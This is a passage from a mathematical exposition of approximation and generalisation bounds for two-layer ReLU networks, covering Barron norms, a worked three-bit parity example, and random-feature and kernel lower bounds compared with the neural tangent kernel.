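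With several variables, the frequency in the bound is $\|\omega\|_1$. This is 1 for $\cos(x_1)$ and 100 for $\cos(x_1+\dots+x_{100})$, so the integral rises from 1 to 10,000. No construction can avoid this increase if it must match the target on the whole cube $[-1,1]^{100}$. On the diagonal from $(-1,\dots,-1)$ to $(1,\dots,1)$, the target is $\cos(100\,t)$ with $t$ running from $-1$ to 1, and every neuron with $\|w\|_1=1$ becomes a one-dimensional neuron with input weight at most 1. The total weight must therefore be at least what $\cos(100\,t)$ needs in one dimension, about 12,700.

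### How the constant hides the dimension

Barron's theorem and its ReLU versions have error rates that do not get worse as the dimension $d$ grows, but the constant in front of the rate is an integral over $d$-dimensional space. Barron warned that this constant can be exponentially large in $d$. This can happen even for smooth targets, because enough bounded derivatives make the integral finite but don't by themselves prevent exponential growth.

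Products of one-variable functions show how this happens. The Fourier transform of a product $\prod_j g(x_j)$ is the product of the individual transforms, so $\int|\hat f|=\big(\int|\hat g|\big)^d$. For $g(x)=\cos x$ we have $\int|\hat g|=1$, and the product over $d=100$ coordinates has

$$\int\|\omega\|_1^2\,|\hat f|=d^2=10{,}000 .$$

The function $g(x)=\frac18(9\cos x-\cos3x)$ also has values between $-1$ and 1, and its derivative is $-\frac32\sin^3x$, so its slope never exceeds 1.5. But the absolute values of its coefficients sum to $\frac{10}{8}=1.25$, so $\int|\hat f|=1.25^{100}$, which is about 4.9 billion, and the integral with $\|\omega\|_1^2$ is about $7\times10^{13}$. The two products look alike in any single coordinate. Their integrals differ because the waves that make up the second product partly cancel, and adding up absolute values removes that cancellation.

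The integral is only an upper bound on the norm and depends on how we continue the target outside the region where the data lie, so a large integral does not prove that the norm is large. Only the values on that region matter for learning, so the spectral norm on a bounded region is the infimum of the integral over all continuations. Barron left open how to find the best continuation. According to *Nonlocal techniques for the analysis of deep ReLU neural network approximations* (2025), the infimum depends on the dimension "in a non-transparent way", and determining it is a research question even for a constant function. Constants are difficult because the definition there requires an integrable continuation, and a nonzero constant on all of space is not integrable. The continuation therefore has to fall to zero somewhere, and the way it falls contributes to the integral.

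Shifting a function changes only the phase of $\hat f$, so it leaves the integral of $\|\omega\|_1^2|\hat f|$ unchanged. The integral for a sum of functions is at most the sum of their integrals. Stretching a function by a factor of 2 in every direction halves its frequencies and so divides the integral by 4. Barron gives many examples in which $C_f$ is only of order $\sqrt d$ or $d$, and suggests that functions in engineering and science are often built from such functions.

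The Fourier condition also excludes some functions with small variation norm. The tent $\sigma(x+1)-2\sigma(x)+\sigma(x-1)$ has variation norm 4, but Wu (2021), in *The Barron space*, gives it as an example of a function with infinite spectral norm for $s=2$. Its transform decays only like $1/\omega^2$, so multiplying by $\omega^2$ makes the integral diverge. Extending the tent differently outside the data region does not help, because a finite integral would make the second derivative continuous, and the tent has kinks. A single ReLU neuron whose kink lies inside the data region fails the condition for the same reason. *Spectral Barron space for deep neural network approximation* (2023) cites recent work that finds the spectral space considerably smaller than the space of infinitely wide networks.

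The spectral classes are also somewhat easier to learn because they are smaller. Ma and Yang prove that, over targets with spectral norm at most 1, the best achievable worst-case mean squared error decreases as $n^{-(d+2s)/(2d+2s)}$, up to logarithmic factors, and that deep ReLU networks attain this rate. For $s=2$ the exponent is $-0.58$ in 10 dimensions and $-0.51$ in 100, so in high dimensions the extra smoothness barely improves on $n^{-1/2}$. The result also assumes that the target's norm is small, but the norm can be exponentially large.

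### Targets outside the variation space

Some targets with bounded slope, such as the distance to a circle, have no representation of finite norm. We can still approximate such a target by functions of finite norm. A larger norm allows a better approximation but makes learning harder, and in his 2014 paper Bach chooses the norm that balances the two.

Suppose the loss changes by no more than the prediction does, the inputs have length at most 1, and training minimises the empirical risk over all functions of variation norm at most $\delta$. (In this subsection $\delta$ is a norm, not a failure probability.) The excess risk is at most the approximation error of the best such function plus twice the largest generalisation gap in the class. By the Rademacher bound, this gap is of order $\delta/\sqrt n$.

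For the approximation error, let the target $f^*$ have values and slopes bounded by 1. Bach proves that for ReLU neurons and large enough $\delta$, some function $g$ with norm at most $\delta$ satisfies

$$\sup_{\|x\|\le1}|f^*(x)-g(x)|\;\le\;C(d)\,\delta^{-2/(d+1)}\ln\delta .$$

Bach's proof uses spherical harmonics, the analogue of Fourier series on a sphere, but a rough argument gives the same exponent. Since the target has a bounded first derivative, averaging it over distances of about $h$ changes its values by at most about $h$. The averaged function's derivative of order $(d+3)/2$ is about as large as $h^{-(d+1)/2}$, because every order beyond the first contributes a factor $1/h$. Bach also shows that $(d+3)/2$ bounded derivatives are enough for a finite norm, so a norm of $\delta\approx h^{-(d+1)/2}$ gives an error of $h\approx\delta^{-2/(d+1)}$.

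Ignoring constants and logarithms, we have to minimise

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt n}+\delta^{-2/(d+1)} .$$

The first term rises with $\delta$ and the second falls, so the best choice makes them about equal. This happens at $\delta=n^{(d+1)/(2(d+3))}$, where both terms are $n^{-1/(d+3)}$. For $d=100$ and a million examples, the optimal norm is about 870 and the bound is 0.87, which is useless for a target with values between $-1$ and 1.

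Suppose the target has hidden structure, $f^*(x)=F(W^\top x)$, where $F$ is a function of $s$ variables and the $s$ columns of $W$ are orthonormal. Then $s$ replaces $d$ throughout the exponents in the trade-off, because we can approximate $F$ in $s$ dimensions and substitute $W^\top x$ without changing the norm. The norm stays the same because a neuron $\sigma(v\cdot W^\top x+b)$ equals $\sigma((Wv)\cdot x+b)$, and $Wv$ has the same length as $v$. Learning does not require knowing $W$, since the set of functions with norm at most $\delta$ contains these approximations for every choice of $W$.

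For $s=1$, we can check the approximation step by replacing a function on $[-1,1]$ whose slope is at most 1 with straight lines between points spaced $h$ apart. The error is at most $h$. There are about $2/h$ kinks, each changing the slope by at most 2, so the total weight is at most about $4/h$. If this weight is $\delta$, the error is of order $1/\delta$. Balancing $\delta/\sqrt n$ against $1/\delta$ gives $\delta=n^{1/4}$ and a bound of order $n^{-1/4}$. The same rate holds for *projection pursuit*, a statistical model in which the target is a sum of $k$ unknown one-variable functions of different projections of the input.

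The next table lists Bach's rates for ReLU neurons, up to constants. The factor of $\sqrt d$ arises because each input coordinate is assumed to be bounded, so inputs can have length $\sqrt d$. The last column follows from the exponent of $n$, ignoring logarithms.

| Target | Norm allowed, as $n$ grows | Bound on the excess risk | Increase in $n$ that halves the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | constant | $\sqrt d\;n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
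| Sum of $k$ neurons | constant | $k\sqrt d\;n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| Projection pursuit, $k$ terms | $n^{1/4}$ | $k\sqrt d\;n^{-1/4}\ln n$ | 16 times |
| Function of an unknown $s$-dimensional subspace | $n^{(s+1)/(2(s+3))}$ | $\sqrt d\;n^{-1/(s+3)}\ln n$ | $2^{s+3}$ times (64 for $s=3$) |
| Any function with bounded slope | $n^{(d+1)/(2(d+3))}$ | $n^{-1/(d+3)}\ln n$ | $2^{d+3}$ times |

A single neuron already belongs to the space, so it needs no approximation and its norm is constant. An arbitrary one-variable function of the same projection has to be approximated, which requires many more examples. For $d=100$ and an excess risk of 0.1, the table gives 10,000 examples for the neuron and 100 million for the unknown function, ignoring constants and logarithms.

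The rates for structured targets have no $d$ in the exponent, but their constants may still depend on $d$, according to Bach's 2026 notes, as with the factor $\sqrt d$. If the relevant directions involve only $q$ of the $d$ coordinates, measuring input weights by their $\ell_1$ norm reduces this factor. For a linear target the bound becomes $\sqrt{q\,\ln d/n}$, and for subspaces $\sqrt q$ and a power of $\ln d$ replace $\sqrt d$. The number of coordinates can then exceed the number of examples.

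The best $\delta$ depends on the target's structure, which is usually unknown, so in practice one would try several values and compare them on held-out data. The theorem also assumes that training finds the minimiser over the whole norm ball, and Bach did not find a polynomial-time algorithm that does this with these guarantees.

### A worked example: the parity of three bits

General constructions can be wasteful when the target is simple enough to treat directly. Let the inputs be vectors of 100 bits, each $-1$ or 1, and let the target be the parity of the first three, $p(x)=x_1x_2x_3$. The product depends only on the sum $s=x_1+x_2+x_3$, which takes the values $-3,-1,1,3$, and

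$$p(x)=-s+2\,\sigma(s-1)-2\,\sigma(-s-1).$$

The four cases are easy to check:

| $s$ | $-s$ | $2\sigma(s-1)$ | $-2\sigma(-s-1)$ | Sum | $x_1x_2x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-3$ | 3 | 0 | $-4$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| $-1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | $-1$ | 0 | 0 | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| 3 | $-3$ | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To compute the $\ell_1$ path norm, we write $-s=\sigma(-s)-\sigma(s)$. Each of these two neurons has three input weights of size 1 and no bias, so together they contribute 6. The neurons $\sigma(s-1)$ and $\sigma(-s-1)$ each have three input weights of size 1, a bias of size 1 and an output weight of size 2, so each contributes $2\times4=8$. The total is $6+8+8=22$.

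Another representation starts at the left end and adds a neuron at every change of slope:

$$p(x)=-1+\sigma(s+3)-2\,\sigma(s+1)+2\,\sigma(s-1).$$

The constant contributes 1 and the neurons 6, 8 and 8, so this one has norm 23. Both numbers are valid certificates.

Neither is the smallest. The combination

$$p(x)=-\tfrac12\,\sigma(s+1)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(1-s)+\tfrac32\,\sigma(s-1)-\tfrac32\,\sigma(-s-1)$$

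also agrees with the parity at all four values of $s$. Its output weights sum to 4 in absolute value and each neuron has input weights and bias of total size 4, so its norm is 16. No representation does better. To see this, multiply any representation by $p(x)$ and average over all inputs. The left side becomes 1, so the total weight must be at least 1 divided by the largest average of $p(x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$ over neurons with $\|w\|_1+|b|=1$. For a neuron that uses only the three relevant bits, comparing its outputs as two bits flip shows that this average is at most a quarter of the smallest of $|w_1|,|w_2|,|w_3|$ and $|b|$. These four numbers sum to 1, so the smallest is at most $\frac14$ and the average at most $\frac1{16}$. Weights on the other 97 bits cannot raise it.

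### From the parity's norm to a sample size

Consider a loss that changes by at most the change in the prediction. The part of the generalisation gap that depends on the norm is at most

$$4\times22\times\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(202)}{n}}\approx\frac{287}{\sqrt n},$$

where 202 is twice the number of inputs, including the constant one for the bias. Bringing this below 0.1 takes about 8 million examples, before the confidence term, which is much smaller. With the optimal norm of 16 it still takes about 4.3 million.

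A learner that knows the target is a parity of three bits can do far better, at least on labels without noise. It can try all 161,700 ways of choosing three bits out of 100 and keep a triple whose parity matches every training label. A triple with an error rate above 0.1 matches $n$ independent examples with probability at most $0.9^n$. For $n=150$, the chance that at least one such triple matches every example is at most $161{,}700\times0.9^{150}$, or about 2%. If the bits are independent and uniformly random, every wrong triple gives the wrong label on half of all inputs, so 22 examples are enough to bring the chance of choosing a wrong triple below 5%.

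The certificate therefore requires about 50,000 times as many samples as exhaustive search. The norm bound covers every function of norm at most 22, including sums of neurons that use all 100 bits, while the search covers only 161,700 functions. The certificate's sample size controls only the generalisation gap. A later section discusses whether gradient descent can find the three relevant bits.

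### More bits and more inputs

For a parity of $k$ bits, the sum $s$ takes the values $-k,-k+2,\dots,k$, and the parity alternates between $-1$ and 1 at these points. Joining the points with straight lines gives slopes of $\pm1$, with a change of size 2 at each of the $k-1$ interior points. We therefore need a constant, an initial neuron $\pm\sigma(s+k)$ and, for each interior point $t$, a neuron $\pm2\,\sigma(s-t)$. Their norms add up to

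$$1+2k+\sum_{t}2\,\big(k+|t|\big)=3k^2-2k+2$$

for odd $k$, and one less for even $k$. For $k=3$ this is 23, as above. The norm of this representation grows like $k^2$ because there are about $k$ neurons and each has $k$ input weights. The sample size in the guarantee grows like $k^4$. For ten bits the norm is 281, and a gap below 0.1 requires about 1.3 billion examples.

Irrelevant input bits have weight zero, so they add nothing to the norm. The total number of input bits affects the guarantee only through the logarithm in the Rademacher bound.

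The Fourier construction gives the same growth with a larger constant. The parity of $k$ bits equals $\cos(\pi(k-s)/2)$, a single wave with $\|\omega\|_1=k\pi/2$. For three bits, the wave is zero at the origin, so the constant term drops out of the general bound from earlier in this section, and the bound is about 76. This is more than three times the norm of 22 and almost five times the true minimum, because a cosine is curved everywhere, while parity needs kinks only at the data points.

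### Known symmetries

Sometimes we know that the target does not change under certain transformations of the input, such as rotating an image by a quarter turn. Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Statistical Learning Guarantees for Group-Invariant Barron Functions*, study targets that are unchanged under a finite group $G$ of $|G|$ linear transformations. Their networks replace each neuron by its average over the group,

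$$\frac1{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\sigma(w\cdot gx+b),$$

so every function that the network can compute has the required symmetry.

The certificate is again a random sample of neurons from a representation of the target. Averaging the whole representation over the group changes nothing, because the target is already symmetric. Each sampled neuron, however, becomes an average, which can vary much less. The paper measures the reduction by the largest ratio

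$$\frac{\mathbb E\Big[\big(a\,\frac1{|G|}\sum_{g}\sigma(w\cdot gx+b)\big)^2\Big]}{\mathbb E\big[(a\,\sigma(w\cdot x+b))^2\big]}$$

over all inputs and all permitted distributions of neurons, capped at 1. If we call this factor $\kappa_G$, some symmetric ReLU network with $m$ averaged neurons has mean squared error at most $3\kappa_GV^2/m$, compared with $3V^2/m$ for an ordinary network.

The factor is about $1/|G|$ when the transformed copies of a neuron are active on separate regions. On the square $[-1,1]^2$ with the four quarter turns, the neuron $\sigma(x_1+x_2-\frac32)$ is active only near one corner, so at most one of its four copies is nonzero at any input, and the same accuracy takes about a quarter as many averaged neurons. With a positive bias, the active regions overlap and the reduction is smaller. For example, in one dimension with the reflection $x\mapsto-x$, $\sigma(x-1)$ and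 $\sigma(-x-1)$ are never active together, but $\sigma(x+1)$ and $\sigma(-x+1)$ are both active for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$.

There is no saving for the three-bit parity. Permuting the three bits leaves the parity unchanged, but it also leaves each neuron in the representations above unchanged, because these neurons depend only on the sum $s$, so $\kappa_G=1$.

We also take the largest ratio over every neuron distribution that the definition of the norm permits. If it permits all distributions, these include neurons that are already symmetric, so the factor is 1. To get a smaller factor, we have to restrict the neurons to those whose copies barely overlap. The norm is then an infimum over fewer representations, so it may be larger, and the product $\kappa_GV^2$ falls only if the restriction raises $V^2$ by a smaller factor than it lowers $\kappa_G$.

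Yang and Zhu's bound on the estimation error does not improve as the group $G$ grows. They show that the Rademacher complexity of the symmetric networks with norm at most $Q$ has a bound of the usual order, $Q\sqrt{\ln(d)/n}$. The symmetry therefore reduces the number of neurons the guarantee requires, but not the number of examples. They expect that further assumptions about the input distribution could reduce the number of examples too.

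## Fixed features and features chosen for the target

In the constructions above, the target determined both the neurons of a certificate and their output weights. A learner can instead draw the neurons at random before seeing any data and train only the output weights. A certificate then has to use neurons drawn independently of the target, and its norm depends on how often random draws produce useful ones.

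### Random features

Rahimi and Recht (2008), in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, analyse a simple procedure of this kind for neurons with outputs between $-1$ and 1. The procedure draws $m$ neurons $w_1,\dots,w_m$, usually called *random features*, from a probability distribution $\pi_0$ chosen beforehand. It computes the output of every neuron on every training input and then, with the neurons fixed, chooses the output weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m$ that minimise the training loss, subject to $|\alpha_j|\le C/m$.

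The certificate has to show that good output weights exist for these neurons. Suppose the target has the representation $f^*(x)=\int a^*(w)\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\,d\pi^*(w)$, where $\pi^*$ is the distribution of neurons that suits it. As E and colleagues also do when they compare networks with kernel methods, we can rewrite this as an average over $\pi_0$:

$$f^*(x)=\int \beta(w)\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\,d\pi_0(w),\qquad \beta(w)=a^*(w)\,\frac{d\pi^*}{d\pi_0}(w).$$

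The *density ratio* $d\pi^*/d\pi_0$ at $w$ is how often the target's representation uses neurons near $w$, divided by how often $\pi_0$ produces them. It exists only if every set of neurons with positive probability under $\pi^*$ also has positive probability under $\pi_0$.

If $|\beta(w)|\le C$ everywhere, the network $\frac1m\sum_j\beta(w_j)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$ respects the limit on the output weights, and its expected value at each input is $f^*(x)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the neurons, its root mean squared error is at most

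$$\frac{C}{\sqrt m}\Big(1+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\Big).$$

Sampling neurons from $\pi^*$, as in the argument for the a priori theorem, requires knowing the target. Here only the weights $\beta(w_j)$ depend on the target, and the learner replaces them with weights fitted to the data.

The generalisation gap is also easy to bound. With the neurons fixed, the average correlation of each one with the random signs is at most $1/\sqrt n$ in absolute value, and the output weights add up to at most $C$, so the Rademacher complexity is at most $C/\sqrt n$. The factor $\ln d$ from the earlier bound disappears because there is no longer a maximum over neurons. For a loss that depends on $y f(x)$ and has slope at most $A$, Rahimi and Recht conclude that the excess risk, relative to the best function with $|\beta|\le C$, is of order

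$$\Big(\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac1{\sqrt m}\Big)\,A\,C\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$. With the constants from their proof, the hinge loss, $C=5$ and $\delta=0.05$, a million examples and a million neurons give a bound of about 0.07.

The theorem also covers training, because fitting the output weights is a convex problem and a computer can find the minimiser used in the proof. The a priori theorem for full networks instead assumes that training reaches a low enough penalised loss.

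### The cost of a poor match

Suppose that $\pi_0$ gives probability $q$ to the set of neurons that the target uses, and that it produces them in the right proportions within that set. The density ratio is then $1/q$ on the set and zero elsewhere. If $|a^*(w)|=V$ for every neuron, the output weights $\beta$ have absolute value $V/q$ on the set, and their root mean square, which bounds the kernel norm, is $V/\sqrt q$. The expected mean squared error of the sampled network is at most

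$$\frac{\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\beta(w)^2}{m}=\frac{V^2}{q\,m} .$$

This is the bound for a network of $qm$ neurons drawn from $\pi^*$. On average $qm$ of the $m$ neurons fall in the useful set, and the rest get weight zero.

As shown in the previous section, the parity of three bits out of 100 has a representation with four neurons and the smallest possible norm, 16. To sample a neuron from $\pi_0$, we pick three of the 100 coordinates at random and then one of the four neurons on those coordinates, in the proportions of that representation. We pick the right coordinates with probability $q=1/161{,}700$, so the bound on the kernel norm is $16\sqrt{161{,}700}\approx6{,}400$. To bring the bound on the mean squared error down to 0.1, we need 2,560 neurons if we know the coordinates and about 414 million if we don't.

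The single ReLU neuron $\sigma(w^*\cdot x)$ from the section on norms is the limiting case of this calculation as $q$ goes to zero. Its $\pi^*$ is a point mass at $w^*$, which has no density relative to the uniform distribution, so its kernel norm is infinite although its variation norm is 1.

Averaging over neighbouring neurons gives an approximation with a finite kernel norm, but the norm grows quickly with dimension. The fraction of directions within 30 degrees of $w^*$ is about one in 3,500 in 10 dimensions and about $7\times10^{-32}$ in 100 dimensions, so the bound on the average's kernel norm rises from about 60 to about $4\times10^{15}$.

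Some approximations need a smaller norm. For standard Gaussian inputs and $\|w^*\|_2=1$, the function $\frac12\,w^*\cdot x+0.40$ has a root mean squared error of 0.30, while the average over neighbours is only guaranteed to be within 0.52. The kernel norm of its linear part is $\sqrt D$ in $D$ dimensions, or 10 for $D=100$. Fixed features can therefore learn the rough shape of a neuron without a huge norm, but the kink is much harder to fit.

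### An experiment with one neuron

E and colleagues compared how fast the error falls for a two-layer network and for kernel ridge regression when the target is a single ReLU neuron. Kernel ridge regression minimises the squared training error plus a penalty on the kernel norm, and they used the kernel of uniformly distributed neurons. Assuming that the population risk decreases as $n^{-\beta}$, they estimated $\beta$ in three dimensions. The last two columns of the table convert these exponents into the factor by which $n$ must grow to reduce the error tenfold.

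| Dimension | Exponent, network | Exponent, kernel | Increase in $n$, network | Increase in $n$, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.50 | 7 times | 100 times |
| 100 | 1.23 | 0.35 | 6.5 times | 720 times |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 0.14 | 9.6 times | 14 million times |

The network's exponent hardly depends on the dimension, while the kernel method's falls almost to zero as the dimension grows. The network's exponent is also better than the guaranteed $\frac12$, which has to hold for every target of bounded norm. But an exponent doesn't determine the error at a given sample size, and a power law fitted over a limited range may not hold for the enormous samples in the last column.

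### Lower bounds for fixed features

A kernel method may learn slowly only because it has the wrong kernel, so ruling out fixed features in general requires an argument that covers every way of choosing them.

Approximating even a linear target with random features can require a number of features proportional to the input dimension $d$. In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) consider the target $v\cdot x$ with $\|v\|_2=1$ and random linear features $w_j\cdot x$. Any linear combination of $m$ such features has a weight vector in the random $m$-dimensional subspace spanned by the $w_j$. Projecting $v$ onto this subspace keeps, on average, a fraction $m/d$ of its squared length. If $m\le d/2$, the mean squared error for Gaussian inputs is at least $\frac14$ with high probability, whatever the output weights.

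Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, obtain a much larger bound for parities by a similar count. If the input consists of $d$ independent, uniformly random bits, the $2^d$ parities are orthonormal: each has mean square 1 and any two are uncorrelated. Take any $m$ features and let $P$ be the projection onto the functions they span. The smallest mean squared error for a parity $h$ is $1-\|Ph\|^2$. Since the span has dimension at most $m$, the numbers $\|Ph\|^2$ add up to at most $m$ over all parities. The average error is therefore at least $1-m/2^d$, and an error of at most $\eta$ for every parity requires

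$$m\ge(1-\eta)\,2^d .$$

For 20 bits and $\eta=0.1$, this is about 944,000 features. The argument does not restrict the output weights, and the features can be arbitrary functions.

The same argument applies to smaller sets of parities. There are 161,700 parities of three bits out of 100, so an error of 0.1 for all of them requires at least 145,530 features, even if whoever chooses the features knows that the target is one of these parities. The four neurons on each triple of coordinates, 646,800 in total, represent all these parities exactly, so the bound is within a factor of five of the minimum number of features needed.

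Single neurons take more work, because neurons with different input weights can be strongly correlated. Yehudai and Shamir combine about $6d^2$ ReLU neurons with the same direction into a zigzag function $\psi(w\cdot x)$, where $\|w\|_2=d$. For standard Gaussian inputs, $w\cdot x$ runs through many periods of the zigzag, and any fixed function has an exponentially small correlation with it for most directions $w$. A combination of $m$ features with output weights of size at most $U$ therefore has squared distance at least

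$$\frac16-2\,m\,U\,e^{-cd}$$

from the zigzag in most directions, where $c>0$ is a constant. If the features could approximate every neuron in the zigzag well, adding up these approximations would give a good approximation of the zigzag. At least one of the neurons must therefore be hard to approximate. After rescaling, its input weights have length $d^3$, and a mean squared error of at most $\frac1{50}$ requires $m\,U\ge e^{cd}/(200d^4)$, with another constant $c$.

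This does not rule out using few features with enormous output weights. Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that this would not help, and Kamath and colleagues proved it by showing that the number of features must be exponential regardless of the size of the weights. The table lists the conditions of each result.

| Result | Distribution of inputs | Hard target | What must be exponential in $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
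| Yehudai and Shamir, functions of random projections of $x$ | Standard Gaussian | A neuron in any given direction, with a particular bias | Number of features times largest output weight |
| Yehudai and Shamir, any features drawn in advance | Standard Gaussian | Some neuron | Number of features times largest output weight |
| Kamath and colleagues | Standard Gaussian | Some neuron | Number of features |
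| Kamath and colleagues | Uniformly random bits | Some parity | Number of features |

The neurons in these theorems have input weights of length $d^3$. Rescaling the weights to length 1 shrinks the permitted squared error to $1/(50d^6)$, or $2\times10^{-14}$ for $d=100$. The results therefore don't rule out fitting an ordinary neuron moderately well with far fewer features. They do separate the two kinds of certificate, since the hard neuron has variation norm $d^3$, not counting its bias, and a guarantee based on this norm needs only polynomially many samples in $d$.

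### From features to samples

Kamath and colleagues show that any lower bound on the number of features is also a lower bound on the number of examples a kernel method needs, even though such a method can use infinitely many features without extra computation. This is because a kernel predictor trained on $n$ examples always has the form $\sum_i\beta_i\,k(x_i,x)$, a combination of $n$ functions that do not depend on the labels. The result holds for every kernel, and for both minimum-norm and penalised solutions.

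Any kernel method therefore needs at least 145,530 examples to learn every three-bit parity with a mean squared error of 0.1. This is fewer than the 4.3 million examples in the norm-based guarantee from the previous section, so the two bounds do not show that networks need fewer examples than kernel methods for three bits. For ten bits out of 100, the lower bound for kernels is about 16 trillion examples, compared with 1.3 billion in the norm-based guarantee. That guarantee uses a slightly different loss and assumes that training finds a network of small norm. Neither bound accounts for the time needed to find such a network.

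Kernel methods and networks also have different rates over the variation space as a whole. Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024), in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks*, cite a lower bound of order $n^{-1/d}$ on the worst-case excess risk of any kernel method over targets of bounded Barron norm. At that rate, halving the error when $d=100$ takes $2^{100}$ times as many examples. The networks' bound on the squared error falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithms.

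All the lower bounds in the table above concern the squared loss. A classifier only needs the right sign, and Kamath and colleagues explain why similar results for the error rate are hard to prove. A lower bound that grew faster than any polynomial, for an explicit class of targets, would imply that certain functions require very large two-layer threshold circuits, and proving this was a long-standing open problem in complexity theory when they wrote. They prove a weaker result for classifiers that copy one of $d$ random bits. A learner with fixed features needs a number of features, and hence of examples, proportional to $d$, while a learner that searches for the right bit needs only about $\ln d$ examples.

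The penalty on the output weights matters as much as the choice of neurons. The lower bounds on the number of examples apply to fits with no penalty or with a penalty on the Euclidean norm of the output weights. Kamath and colleagues point out that a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values can be far more powerful. If we use all 646,800 neurons for the three-bit parities and penalise this sum, the relevant norm of the target is 16 again. But the kernel formula no longer helps, so the computer has to handle every neuron explicitly. For ten bits there would be more than $10^{13}$ sets of coordinates to cover.

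### The neural tangent kernel

Some analyses of network training also lead to fixed features, even though they train all the weights. Write $a_k^0$ and $w_k^0$ for the random initial weights of a two-layer ReLU network. If the weights change only slightly, the output changes by approximately

$$\sum_k\Big[(a_k-a_k^0)\,\sigma(w_k^0\cdot x)+a_k^0\,\mathbf 1[w_k^0\cdot x>0]\,(w_k-w_k^0)\cdot x\Big],$$

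where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This expression is linear in the weight changes. Each neuron therefore supplies $d+1$ fixed features: its own initial output and the $d$ input coordinates, each switched on or off by the initial neuron and multiplied by $a_k^0$. The *neural tangent kernel* is the kernel of these features in the limit of infinite width. A certificate in this setting is a set of small weight changes for which the linear expression reproduces the target, and the corresponding kernel norm measures their combined size. (A later section discusses when training stays close enough to its starting point for the approximation to hold.)

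The theorem of Yehudai and Shamir for arbitrary features also covers these. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, prove a different kind of limit, which concerns the number of examples and holds even at infinite width. Their inputs have $d$ coordinates, of which only the first two carry information. For the label $+1$, these two are $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$; for the label $-1$, they are $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$. The four cases are equally likely, and the other $d-2$ coordinates are random bits. Four neurons compute the label exactly:

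$$y=\sigma(x_1)+\sigma(-x_1)-\sigma(x_2)-\sigma(-x_2).$$

This certificate has path norm 4 and margin 1. Wei and colleagues show that the global minimiser of the logistic loss with a very small weight-decay penalty has an error rate of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ if the network has at least four neurons. By contrast, with probability at least $1-d^{-5}$ over a training set of up to $d^2$ examples, every predictor of the form $\sum_i\beta_iK(x_i,x)$, where $K$ is the tangent kernel, has an error rate above a positive constant. For $d=1{,}000$ and a million examples, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 0.03, while the kernel's error rate stays above the constant.

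A heuristic count explains the $d^2$. On these inputs $|x_1|=x_1^2$ and $|x_2|=x_2^2$, so the label equals $x_1^2-x_2^2$, and no linear function is correlated with it. The tangent kernel weights all directions equally, so it does not favour this quadratic function over the roughly $d^2/2$ others. Wei and colleagues similarly argue that concentrating on a few informative neurons would require a very large kernel norm, so with few examples the predictor fits the training labels using the noise coordinates.

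The gap in the number of examples is a factor of $d$, much smaller than the exponential gaps above, but it applies to the error rate as well as to a truncated squared loss. The network's advantage also depends on the penalty. Weight decay controls the Euclidean path norm, and the inputs have length about $\sqrt d$, which is why $d$ appears in $\sqrt{d/n}$. With a penalty on the $\ell_1$ path norm, the hinge-loss bound from the section on finite-sample guarantees would have $\ln d$ in place of this $d$.

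### Where fixed features do well

Fixed features make training tractable. For uniformly distributed ReLU neurons in $D$ dimensions, the kernel even has a simple formula, which Bach gives in terms of the angle $\varphi$ between two inputs:

$$k(x,x')=\frac{\|x\|_2\,\|x'\|_2}{2\pi D}\big(\sin\varphi+(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi\big).$$

Kernel ridge regression with the squared norm as its penalty then amounts to solving $n$ linear equations, without sampling any neurons. A fit of smallest variation norm also needs at most $n$ neurons, but we do not know in advance which ones. At each step, Bach's algorithm adds the neuron $v$ that maximises $\big|\sum_i g_i\,\sigma(v\cdot x_i)\big|$, where the numbers $g_i$ come from the current errors. Finding this neuron is NP-hard in general, and so is finding one whose value is within a constant factor of the maximum, though particular data sets may be easier.

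In practice, random features can also save a lot of computation. Rahimi and Recht compared them with AdaBoost, which selects its features one at a time, on three classification problems. The features were decision stumps, which check whether one coordinate exceeds a threshold. Reaching almost the same accuracy took more stumps when they were random, but for a given error rate the random stumps were 10 to 1,000 times faster. In one data set, about 200 of the 223 coordinates were irrelevant. Because a stump uses only one coordinate, about one random stump in ten was still useful, compared with one in 161,700 for the neurons that compute a three-bit parity.

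Some targets, such as the function $\|x\|_2$ in the section on norms, gain little from adaptive neurons. Very smooth targets also have finite kernel norm. Bach derives his results for smooth functions and for arbitrary functions of bounded slope by constructing approximations in the kernel space of uniform neurons. In the worst case over all functions of bounded slope, the uniform kernel therefore has the same slow bound, of order $n^{-1/(d+3)}$ up to logarithms, as a network with bounded variation norm. The two differ when the target depends on only a few directions. A twice differentiable function of one projection has a variation norm that does not grow with the dimension, but it still needs about $d/2$ derivatives to guarantee a finite kernel norm.

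Low-degree polynomials are also a favourable case. Yehudai and Shamir construct a random-feature certificate for them using neurons whose activation equals its Taylor series. If the polynomial has degree at most $k$ and coefficients of size at most 1, the output weights $\beta(w)$ are at most $(12d)^{2k^2}$ times a constant that depends on the activation and $k$. This bound is polynomial in $d$ for a fixed degree, but the factor $(12d)^{2k^2}$ is already about $4\times10^{16}$ for quadratic polynomials in ten variables. Yehudai and Shamir use the certificate to prove that stochastic gradient descent on a sufficiently wide network performs nearly as well as the best such polynomial. This is consistent with their lower bound because a low-degree polynomial cannot closely approximate a steep ReLU neuron.

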